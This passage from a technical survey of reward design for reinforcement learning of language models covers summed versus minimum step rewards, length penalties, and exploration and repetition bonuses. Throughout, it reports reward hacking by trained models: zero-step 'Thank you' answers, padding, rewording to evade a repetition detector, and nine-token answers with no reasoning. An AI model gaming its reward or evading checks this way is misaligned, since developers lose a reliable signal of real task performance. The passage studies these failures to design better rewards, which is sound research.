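Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. In their method, PURE, the step reward for a whole solution is

min(p_1, p_2, …, p_n),

where n is the number of steps. An extra step can lower this minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In the four-step example the minimum is 0.7 with or without the ten copies. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the minimum as its return, and later steps receive 0. The reasoning is that earlier steps led the model to its worst step, while later ones cannot change the solution's score.

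Multiplying the scores would also stop the model from gaining by repetition, but it would penalise longer solutions even when all the steps are good. Four steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.66, and fourteen have a product of 0.23. *PSPO* (2024) notes that a model trained on such a product tends to write fewer steps. Adding the logarithms of the scores, a form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tends to favour fewer steps, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product.

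Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both runs with the sum collapsed at training step 25, whether or not they also used answer checks. By step 80, their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the starting model. The runs with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

They named three kinds of hacking:

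- "Only thinking, not solving": the model describes how one might approach the problem but never does the calculation. Planning steps score well and calculations sometimes contain errors, so the sum makes planning more likely and calculation less likely.
- "Extremely few steps (1 step)": the model writes its whole solution as one block. The training code split steps at blank lines, and the model stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues traced this to a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.
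- "Extremely few steps (0 step)": the model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what follows, so it cannot tell that a harmless remark is the entire response.

The zero-step failure appeared in every experiment that used the minimum without answer checks. In the main run it began around training step 270, so the minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Training only on step scores also led to hacking in other experiments. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model ended up writing its solution as a single step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models could reach scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of problems.

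Answer checks made training more stable but did not remove every failure. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined the minimum with answer checks and doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed at step 365. The minimum had removed the gain from adding steps, but these responses received the full reward for a correct answer, and the process reward model did not score their repetition as a fault. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive responses a reward of 0, but the model then learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

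With the ordinary weight, the combination gave the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks on all three models tested. The comparison uses the best saved version from each run.

| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

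The combined runs used known answers for only about a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. On one benchmark, runs with step scores matched the accuracy of runs with answer checks alone in about 30% as many training steps.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the five benchmark scores for step scores alone are reported as averaging 49.3 but average 48.3, so step scores alone did no better than answer checks alone. Combining the two raised the average to 53.3, but most of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. The combined run solved 33 of them, and the run with answer checks alone solved 24. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models depend less on AMC23.

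*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model that checks each step in writing and then gives one verdict on the whole solution, instead of adding up step scores. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this verdict, with a check on the output format, gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. Step-by-step checking can therefore improve training without a separate reward for each step.

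### Repeated critiques

Payment for intermediate work also causes trouble outside mathematics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and say which answer is better. Guessing gives the right choice half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of a sound critique. They therefore added a process reward for critiques that resemble those written by people:

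R = 1 + λ × r_process for a correct choice,
R = 0 for a wrong choice,
R = −1 for an invalid format.

The term r_process is 1 if the similarity to the human critique exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is at most 1.

Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model then produced far too many critiques, because extra points could raise recall but never lower it. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also falls when the model makes points that the human did not. In long training runs, however, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Responses became very long and the process reward rose, while the reward for correct choices fell. The researchers fixed this by instructing the language model that measured similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

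Like Zhang and colleagues' reasoning bonus, the bonus in this formula was already bounded and withheld from wrong choices. With λ = 1, however, these safeguards guarantee only that the best policy keeps at least half of the highest possible accuracy, so the decline that Wang and colleagues saw was still possible. Wang and colleagues had to correct the measurement as well as the formula.

Accuracy was still higher with the process-reward bonus on all seven benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' comparison using the 7-billion-parameter model. They report average accuracy of 0.648 with the process reward and 0.616 without it, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. However, the seven scores they list for the model with the process reward average 0.634, which reduces the gain to 1.9 points.

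Designers can also withdraw a step reward once it is no longer needed. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting images and reflecting on its work. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the task reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this and gave an average score of 0.568 across three types of task, slightly above the 0.559 from training on the task reward alone.

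### Partial credit up to the first mistake

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, worked out when partial credit gives a model a reason to write longer wrong answers. Their method, Cliff, has a teacher model find the first mistake in each wrong solution. It then changes the advantages that GRPO assigns to the tokens:

- A_cor − b for every token of a correct solution,
- λA_cor − b for tokens before the first mistake,
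- A_inc − b for tokens from the first mistake onward.

A_cor and A_inc are GRPO's usual advantages for correct and incorrect solutions. The weight λ sets how much credit a sound beginning gets. Subtracting b, the average over all tokens in the group, makes the new advantages average zero.

In the earlier group of four attempts with one success, A_cor is 1.73 and A_inc is −0.58. If each attempt has 1,000 tokens and each failed one goes wrong halfway through, then with λ = 1, b is 0.87 and every token before a mistake gets an advantage of +0.87. The model can raise its total advantage by writing more harmless text before it goes wrong. With λ = 0, b is 0.22 and the same tokens get −0.22, so extra text lowers the total. Tokens after the mistake get a lower advantage still, −0.79.

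Han and colleagues give two conditions for groups where b is positive, meaning that the update as a whole favours longer responses. A correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than a wrong one. It is enough for this that λ is smaller than the average length of correct solutions divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their experiments. A wrong solution must also be unable to raise its total by extending its sound beginning, which requires

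λA_cor − b ≤ 0, or λ ≤ b / A_cor.

In practice b was about 0.05, so λ had to be close to zero and was set to zero. When b is negative, tokens before a mistake get a positive advantage even with λ = 0, but the update as a whole then favours shorter responses.

Cliff treats a response that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. A teacher may find no mistake in an unfinished solution, and without this rule the whole response would then count as a correct beginning.

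The experiments support the analysis. Han and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. With λ = 0, accuracy was 65.7% and responses averaged 1,506 tokens. With λ = 1, accuracy was 64.0% and responses averaged 1,959 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 61.7%, and GRPO with the same teacher judging only whole solutions reached 62.4%, so most of the improvement came from locating the mistake. On programming tasks with another small model, Phi-4-mini, Cliff did no better than whole-solution judging by the strongest teacher, and both scored 24.9%.

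## Rewards and penalties for the length of reasoning

Adding up step scores made models write more, because each extra step earned reward. Developers sometimes want longer reasoning, because it lets a model check a result or try a second approach when the first fails, which often raises accuracy on hard problems. But every token takes computing time, and models trained only on correct answers often write far more than they need. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) report that a small reasoning model can write over 6,000 tokens on a problem from the MATH benchmark, where human solutions average about 200. Developers therefore reward length when a model stops too early and penalise it when the model goes on too long.

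### Paying wrong answers to be longer

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, began with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no term for length. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned from long worked examples. Both models' reasoning grew longer until many responses no longer fitted into the 16,000 tokens shared by prompt and response. Responses cut off at this limit had no final answer, so training accuracy fell, eventually to near zero.

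Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on the length L of the response:

R(L) = r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)).

L_max is the longest response allowed. The reward moves smoothly from r_start at length 0 to r_end at L_max. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10 instead.

| Length as a share of the limit | One quarter | One half | Three quarters |
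|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Wrong answer | −8.54 | −5.00 | −1.46 |

The cosine reward is meant to make a model answer quickly when it knows the answer and keep thinking when it would probably be wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept both length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and benchmark scores improved. When Yeo and colleagues instead made the reward for a correct answer rise with length, from 0 to 10, responses grew extremely fast and the model often failed to stop before the limit.

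With enough training, the model learned an easier way to lengthen its reasoning, repeating itself on hard questions as the models trained on summed step scores had done. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a word the researchers counted as a rough measure of how often the model tried another approach.

The weights explain why repetition was worthwhile. Suppose the model pads its response without changing its probability p of being right. Going from a quarter to three quarters of the limit raises the reward of a wrong answer by 7.07 and lowers that of a correct one by 0.71. The expected change is

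7.07(1 − p) − 0.71p,

which is positive whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is the same for any two lengths below the limit, because one curve is ten times as tall as the other and otherwise has the same shape. On any question the model gets wrong more than about one time in eleven, meaningless text therefore raises its expected reward. This agrees with what Yeo and colleagues observed: the lower the training accuracy, the stronger the pressure to write more and the more the model repeated itself.

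They responded with a repetition penalty. A program scans the response and subtracts 0.05 for each token in any 40-token run that has already appeared. An exact copy of a 400-token passage loses 20 points, twice the most that a wrong answer can gain from being longer. The model trained with this penalty scored higher on the benchmarks and wrote shorter reasoning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the cosine reward and the repetition penalty raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%, while training the same model with the plain reward led to collapse. However, the penalty only catches exact copies, and the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments evaded a repetition detector by rewording its text.

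Yeo and colleagues also gave the correctness reward and the repetition penalty separate discount factors. A factor below 1 on the penalty concentrates it on the tokens in and just before the repeated text. With no discount on the correctness reward, accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rose from 50.4% to between 55.7% and 58.0%, depending on the penalty's factor. When both factors were 0.99, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. At 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004% of its value, so the early steps of a long solution receive almost none of the reward. The model began to abandon each approach unless it led to an answer quickly, which shows that a discount factor can act as a length penalty even when the reward formula has none.

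*Gazal-R1* (2025) applied the cosine reward to a medical model. It reports that responses gradually became longer and interprets this as more thorough reasoning. Length alone is weak evidence for that, since padding would also make responses longer.

### A price per token

A common length penalty charges correct answers a fixed price for each token:

R = 1 − γL for a correct answer of length L,
R = 0 for a wrong answer.

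Here γ is the price per token, not a discount factor. Suppose one policy writes 8,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while another writes 2,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Their expected rewards are

0.8(1 − 8,000γ) = 0.8 − 6,400γ and
0.6(1 − 2,000γ) = 0.6 − 1,200γ.

The two policies earn equal rewards when 5,200γ = 0.2, so the shorter policy earns more once γ exceeds about 0.0000385. Favouring the shorter policy might be a good trade for a chatbot that answers millions of simple questions, but it would not be for a program that checks drug doses.

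At the break-even value of γ, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens still earns 0.69, far more than a wrong one. As with Zhang and colleagues' reasoning bonus, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one does not by itself protect accuracy, but a small weight limits the loss. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a γ of at most 0.00000625, the penalty never exceeds 0.1, so the best policy keeps at least 90% of the highest accuracy available.

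Huang and colleagues required correct answers to outrank wrong ones in their method, HAPO. It compares the length L of each response with h, the length of the shortest correct answer the model has so far given to the same problem. The length term is cos(πL / 2h), which falls from 1 at length 0 to 0 at length h and −1 at length 2h, and stays at −1 beyond that. A correct answer receives 1 plus this term, with a minimum of 0.3. A wrong answer receives the term if it is negative and 0 otherwise. A policy that is right 80% of the time at length 2h therefore averages 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04, which is less than the 0.3 × 1.71 = 0.51 averaged by a policy that is right only 30% of the time at length h/2.

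The standard also gets stricter during training, and a single lucky guess can permanently lower h. Even so, in experiments on three small models, HAPO shortened responses by 33% to 59% with accuracy losses of only 2% to 5%.

### Comparing correct answers with each other

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) investigated why a fixed penalty per token reduces accuracy so much. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy and average token counts for grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (AIME 2025) and all four of their mathematics benchmarks.

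| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, fixed penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, repaired penalty | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR, correctness only | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 | 72.5%, 4,182 |
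| DeepScaleR, fixed penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 | 68.3%, 2,981 |
| DeepScaleR, repaired penalty | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

They identify two faults. One, which they call dilution of the length baseline, comes from GRPO's comparison with the group mean. If n of the G answers in a group are correct and the correct ones have average length M, then a correct answer of length L has the advantage

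(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)M)

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their average is 6,000, but the formula compares each of them with a quarter of that, 1,500 tokens. Both then count as too long, even the shorter one.

This lower baseline does not affect the choice between the two correct answers, because their advantages differ by 4,000γ whatever the baseline is. But the penalty does reduce the benefit of being correct. It multiplies the average advantage of the correct answers by 1 − γM, giving (1 − n/G)(1 − γM). Dilution is therefore the same trade between accuracy and length as in the two-policy example, but within a single group.

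The other fault is that a fixed penalty doesn't adjust to difficulty. Peng and colleagues argue that it is too high for hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too low for easy ones. Their results support only the claim about hard problems. The fixed penalty did lower accuracy on AIME 2025, but it lowered accuracy far more on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where DeepScaleR's answers shrank to 224 tokens and its accuracy fell by 10 points.

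GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in all four attempts, using 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so the division cancels the penalty coefficient γ, and the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 whether γ is large or tiny. On problems the model always solves, the update therefore depends only on length.

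The repair calculates separate advantages for correctness and length, and subtracts β times the length advantage. Each correct answer gets a length score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for longer answers. Its length advantage is

(n/G) × (its length score − the average length score of the other correct answers).

Wrong answers have a length advantage of 0. The length advantages of the correct answers in a group add up to 0, so the penalty no longer puts correct answers as a whole at a disadvantage to wrong ones. The penalty is multiplied by n/G, the share of attempts that succeeded, so it is weaker on hard problems.

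Peng and colleagues tested the two changes on DeepSeek-R1-Distill by removing one at a time. Without the difficulty factor n/G, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 21.9%, the same as before training, with 8,992 tokens. Without the separate comparison among correct answers, accuracy was 25.4%, with 11,111 tokens. The difficulty factor accounts for most of the accuracy gain, and the separate comparison mainly saves tokens. The token saving is hard to reconcile with the dilution argument, because if the diluted baseline had penalised length too heavily, restoring it by removing the separate comparison should have made answers shorter, but they became longer.

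Some trade-off remained after the repair. In a separate test, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 24.9% to 23.1%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

### A weaker penalty on hard problems

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, also scaled the penalty by the success rate, but they left short and medium responses alone. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling, with a limit of 16,000 output tokens. The penalty applies only in a buffer zone of width B just below the limit L_max:

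P = (L_max − B − L) / B.

The length penalty P is 0 for responses that end before the zone leading up to the length limit, then falls from 0 at the start of the zone to −1 at the limit. The total reward is r_task + λP. With λ fixed at 1, a correct answer that only just fits within the limit gets almost no reward, like a short wrong answer. In the difficulty-aware version, λ for a correct answer is the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. If only two of sixteen attempts succeed, a correct answer at the limit loses 0.125 instead of 1. For wrong answers and unfinished responses, λ stays at 1, so the model cannot benefit from using up the whole budget without answering.

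The fixed and difficulty-aware runs used the same starting model, data and training algorithm. Pardinas and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for testing. The table again gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Training | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (general) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.3%, 16,600 | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 | 61.4%, 14,900 |
| Fixed penalty | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
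| Difficulty-aware penalty | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The difficulty-aware penalty gave higher accuracy than the fixed penalty on all four benchmarks, with 2% to about 28% more tokens. The largest gain, 6.6 points on AIME 2025, is based on 600 responses to the same 30 problems by models from two training runs. On the problems that were hardest for the fixed-penalty model, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and responses became longer, as intended.

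Correct answers became shorter on the problems that the fixed-penalty model usually solved. The formula does not explain this, because the difficulty-aware penalty is never larger than the fixed one. The model may have learned to reason more efficiently in general, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Another weakness is that a penalty applied to wrong answers as well as correct ones trains the model to fail in fewer tokens. Suppose the reward is r_task − λL and all four attempts at a hard problem fail, again with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. GRPO gives them the same advantages as before, from 1.07 for the shortest to −1.60 for the longest, and a smaller λ doesn't change these values. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried several values of λ with an additive penalty. Each time,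 responses quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered.

Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies instead:

R = r_task / (1 + αL/M).

Here M is the average length of all responses in the group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At the chosen value of 0.33, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so a group of only wrong answers produces no update.

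The per-token penalty formula already exempts wrong answers, but it only works when answers are clearly right or wrong. Multiplying the task reward by a length term also works when the reward is a matter of degree, such as a score for the quality of a chat response. Since M is the average length for each problem, the formula allows longer answers on hard problems that need them.

Li and colleagues chose the largest α for which a response of average length with the highest task reward in its group almost never had a negative advantage. This condition can fail when every response in a group is equally good, because only length separates them and some must fall below the average reward. They therefore left such groups out of training.

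On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy and shortened responses. Before training, the model averaged 68.4% accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, with 9,406 tokens. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy to 71.1% with 8,970 tokens, and the rescaled reward raised it to 73.5% with 5,340. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the rescaled reward used about a third fewer tokens but scored slightly lower than the one trained with GRPO, 41.6% against 42.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy can rise because shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter.

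Their chat experiments dealt with a different cause of long responses. The task reward came from a model trained to predict human preferences, and such models tend to favour long responses. Under GRPO, the average response of Qwen3-8B on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With the rescaled reward, the score reached 92.8 at an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer responses.

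A length penalty applied by multiplication still needs a suitable strength. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Their accuracy measure ignored synonyms, so the model listed many emotion words, which raised its chance of matching the right ones. They tried three length factors, each equal to 1 until the list was longer than the correct one. For a list of six words when the correct list has three, the factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than a point, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. With the strictest factor, however, the reward deteriorated during training.

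### Nine tokens

A model can also stop reasoning when the reward has no term for length. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave Qwen3-8B two research ideas and asked which would do better on a given benchmark. They also wanted the model to explain its choice. The reward was +3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one. The model also gained 0.5 points for marking off a section for reasoning and 0.5 for labelling the answer, and lost 0.5 for each of these it left out.

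After more than 23,000 training steps, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The length then collapsed to nine tokens and stayed there, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model wrote only what it needed for the format points and the prediction, with no reasoning. The limit of 3,600 tokens may explain the switch to short responses, since a response that runs past the limit never gets to the answer.

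Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, but one can also see it as an efficient answer to the reward as written. Nothing in the formula depended on what the reasoning said, so the model lost no reward by leaving it out and avoided the risk of running out of space. This task may not need written reasoning either. A version of the model trained on labelled examples to give only the answer was right on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 71.4% for one that learned to reason coherently before answering. Lian and colleagues also got better results on their emotion task after they removed the reasoning.

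The researchers wanted explanations as well as predictions, and the nine-token model served that goal less well while earning about the same reward, so it is fair to call the result reward hacking. If they had wanted only predictions, the model would have been an improvement, because it earned similar reward with far fewer tokens. No term in the reward favoured short responses in themselves, but the format points, which were meant to encourage reasoning, were awarded in full even when the section was empty.

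Mule and colleagues then penalised responses of fewer than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for diverging from the starting model. The model padded its responses by repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. Like the cosine reward, the minimum length encouraged the model to add text regardless of its content.

Training the model on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning worked better. With one version of GRPO, the model then wrote coherent explanations. With another, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was the same 71.4%, but the explanations got shorter during training and often became superficial. For example, the model would choose an idea for being "more recent" when neither description included a date.

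## Bonuses for new answers and penalties for repeated mistakes

Most of the rewards described so far score a response by itself or against others in its group. HAPO instead compares each response with the shortest correct answer found earlier in training. A history-based term like this can give the same response different rewards early and late in training.

Developers mostly use reward terms based on a model's past answers to keep it from settling on just a few. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers even on training questions it has never solved. Those questions produce no updates themselves, but the model's answers become less varied on the questions it can solve, and this loss of variety carries over to the unsolved ones.

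A reward term that depends on the model's earlier answers changes the objective during training. In the three-policy example, with a penalty weight of 1 and a novelty weight of 0.3, policy C scored highest because it kept trying unusual approaches. If those approaches became familiar and its novelty fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its total would drop from 0.57 to 0.39, and policy B would lead again with 0.53. A fading bonus can therefore reverse the harm it caused if training lasts long enough.

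### Counting visits

Bonuses for new answers come from work on agents that explore mazes and games. An agent's estimate of an action's average reward is less certain after two tries than after 200, and the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tries. In 2008, Strehl and Littman gave an agent a bonus of β/√N for each action, so the bonus shrank with the uncertainty.

Plain counting fails in large environments, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen, learns from that screen, and then gives a new estimate ρ′. The pseudo-count is

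ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the estimate rises from 2/10 to 3/11, the pseudo-count is 2, which is the true count for a screen seen twice in ten observations. Seeing one screen also raises the estimates for similar screens, so the method works even for screens that never repeat exactly. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

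### The noisy TV

Some agents instead earn a bonus for surprise, measured as a second network's error in predicting what the agent will see next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this bonus in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents without the bonus never found the goal, while those with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

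Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. The test was inspired by the noisy-TV problem, a thought experiment in which an agent watches a television forever. The surprise bonus normally fades as the prediction network improves with experience, but the network cannot learn to predict random images. The television drastically slowed learning, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

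*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and an early remedy to 1991. The remedy rewards decreases in the prediction error instead of the error itself, because the error on random images stops falling. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes using the error as a potential, as in the shaping theorem, so that the agent loses as much reward by looking away from the screen as it gained by turning to it.

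A count-based bonus only partly protects an agent from being drawn to random noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent whose first move is a permanent choice. It can learn whether an alarm will ever ring, after which its display stays blank, or it can keep a display of random digits and colours. There are only four possible observations, so all of them soon become familiar. But under an inverse-square-root count bonus, every best policy over 64 or more steps chooses the random display, because its bonus shrinks but stays larger than the bonus for a blank screen.

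A language model can earn a diversity bonus by generating noise. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports an experiment on grade-school mathematics that combined a reward for the correct final answer with one for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the diversity term by the response's similarity to the question, the model switched to random text superficially related to the question.

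### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues counted only final answers, which are far fewer than the texts that lead to them. Even with a large number of samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If the model has given an answer N times to a question, the bonus is

min(1, 1/√N).

The bonus is 1 for N = 1, 0.5 for N = 4 and 0.25 for N = 16, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its weight is 0.1 for the Llama model and 0.2 for the Qwen model. Song and colleagues add it to GRPO's advantage instead of to the reward, so the division by the standard deviation does not rescale it.

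The bonus matters most when all eight attempts in a group fail, because GRPO alone would then produce no update. With the bonus, training favours the attempts with the least familiar answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, every advantage has an absolute value of at least 0.38, so a bonus of at most 0.2 cannot make a wrong answer's advantage positive.

A model could most easily earn this bonus by keeping the same reasoning and writing a different number at the end. It could always choose a new number, so the bonus would never fade. Song and colleagues therefore exclude the final answer from the update "to prevent bonus hacking", so the bonus can only change the reasoning before the answer. This removes the direct incentive, but a model could still learn reasoning that ends in an arbitrary guess.

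With the bonus, the models solved more questions during training, but their test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated wrong answers harm performance on new questions. In a game with random rewards, an agent must try an action many times to learn its value. A wrong mathematical answer is always wrong, yet the bonus still gives half its full value the fourth time a model produces it.

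Song and colleagues tried two baselines that let the signal become negative. The mean baseline subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group, and the constant baseline subtracts a fixed number b_0. With b_0 = 0.5, an answer's signal is positive for its first three occurrences, 0 at the fourth and −0.25 at the sixteenth. On the easier of two training sets, they used b_0 = 1, so the signal is never positive and the bonus becomes a penalty for repetition.

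A constant baseline can penalise correct answers when every response in a group is correct. The task advantages are then all 0, leaving only the exploration signal. If the correct answer has already appeared 100 times, its bonus is 0.1, and subtracting the baseline of 0.5 gives every response a signal of −0.4. Training would make the model less likely to give the correct answer because it had already given it so often. Song and colleagues therefore set the exploration signal to 0 in such groups.

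This exception may also explain part of the improvement on tests, because it gives the model an extra reward for getting all eight attempts right. As they point out, subtracting a constant does not change the update on average, because the model loses the same amount whatever it writes. With the exception, however, the model loses this amount only in groups that contain a wrong answer.

The table gives average accuracy on competition problems with one attempt per problem. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, using the best saved version of the model from each run.

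| Method | Llama, easier set | Llama, harder set | Qwen, easier set | Qwen, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.1% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 40.3% |
| Plain bonus | 23.6% | 21.4% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| Mean baseline | 23.9% | 22.3% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
| Constant baseline | 24.2% | 24.3% | 39.5% | 41.9% |
| Penalty within the group | 24.1% | 22.9% | 39.0% | 41.3% |

The plain bonus beat GRPO in one of four settings, and the constant baseline beat GRPO in all four, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The gain in accuracy did not always come with more variety. For Llama on the harder set, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 47.4% to 44.8%.

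The last row of the table shows a method without memory, which penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current group. In all four settings, this method solved more problems in 32 attempts at the end of training than the constant baseline did. A history-based bonus does not require variety within a group, because eight copies of one rare answer would all earn a high bonus.

### A memory of mistakes

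In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise repeated mistakes instead of rewarding new answers. Their method, MEDS, keeps a memory of the model's wrong responses to each training question. It represents each response by a list of 14 numbers, which are the scores that the model's last 14 layers give to the first token of the final answer. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups similar lists without needing the number of groups in advance.

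If a wrong response belongs to a cluster of a given size, MEDS subtracts

min(α log(size + 1), β)

from its reward. For the two smaller models, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. With natural logarithms, a cluster of two costs 0.11, a cluster of five costs 0.18, and any cluster of seven or more costs 0.2. Both weights are a fifth as large for Qwen3-8B. The model makes 16 attempts at each question per pass through the data, so a common mistake can reach the cap after a single pass.

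The clusters are meant to capture the type of reasoning, which the final answer may not reveal. In one example, the task is to find the smallest number with three different divisors that add up to 2022. The correct answer is 1344. Three wrong responses all gave 1342, but MEDS grouped one of them with a response that gave 1351, separately from the other two. Song and colleagues' method would have counted the three as the same answer.

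Liu and colleagues built MEDS on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that resamples until a group contains both right and wrong answers. They tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy with one attempt, followed by the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4%, 75.4% | 14.6%, 75.7% | 53.9%, 75.6% |
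| GRPO | 45.6%, 74.2% | 51.9%, 81.4% | 50.4%, 78.0% |
| DAPO | 46.6%, 80.3% | 55.6%, 82.9% | 63.1%, 80.2% |
| MEDS | 52.5%, 81.8% | 56.5%, 84.0% | 66.7%, 84.6% |

MEDS has the highest average in every column. Its largest gain over DAPO with one attempt is 5.9 points on Qwen3-1.7B, a model that DAPO made worse. The advertised gain of up to 4.13 points is measured against Qwen3-1.7B before training.

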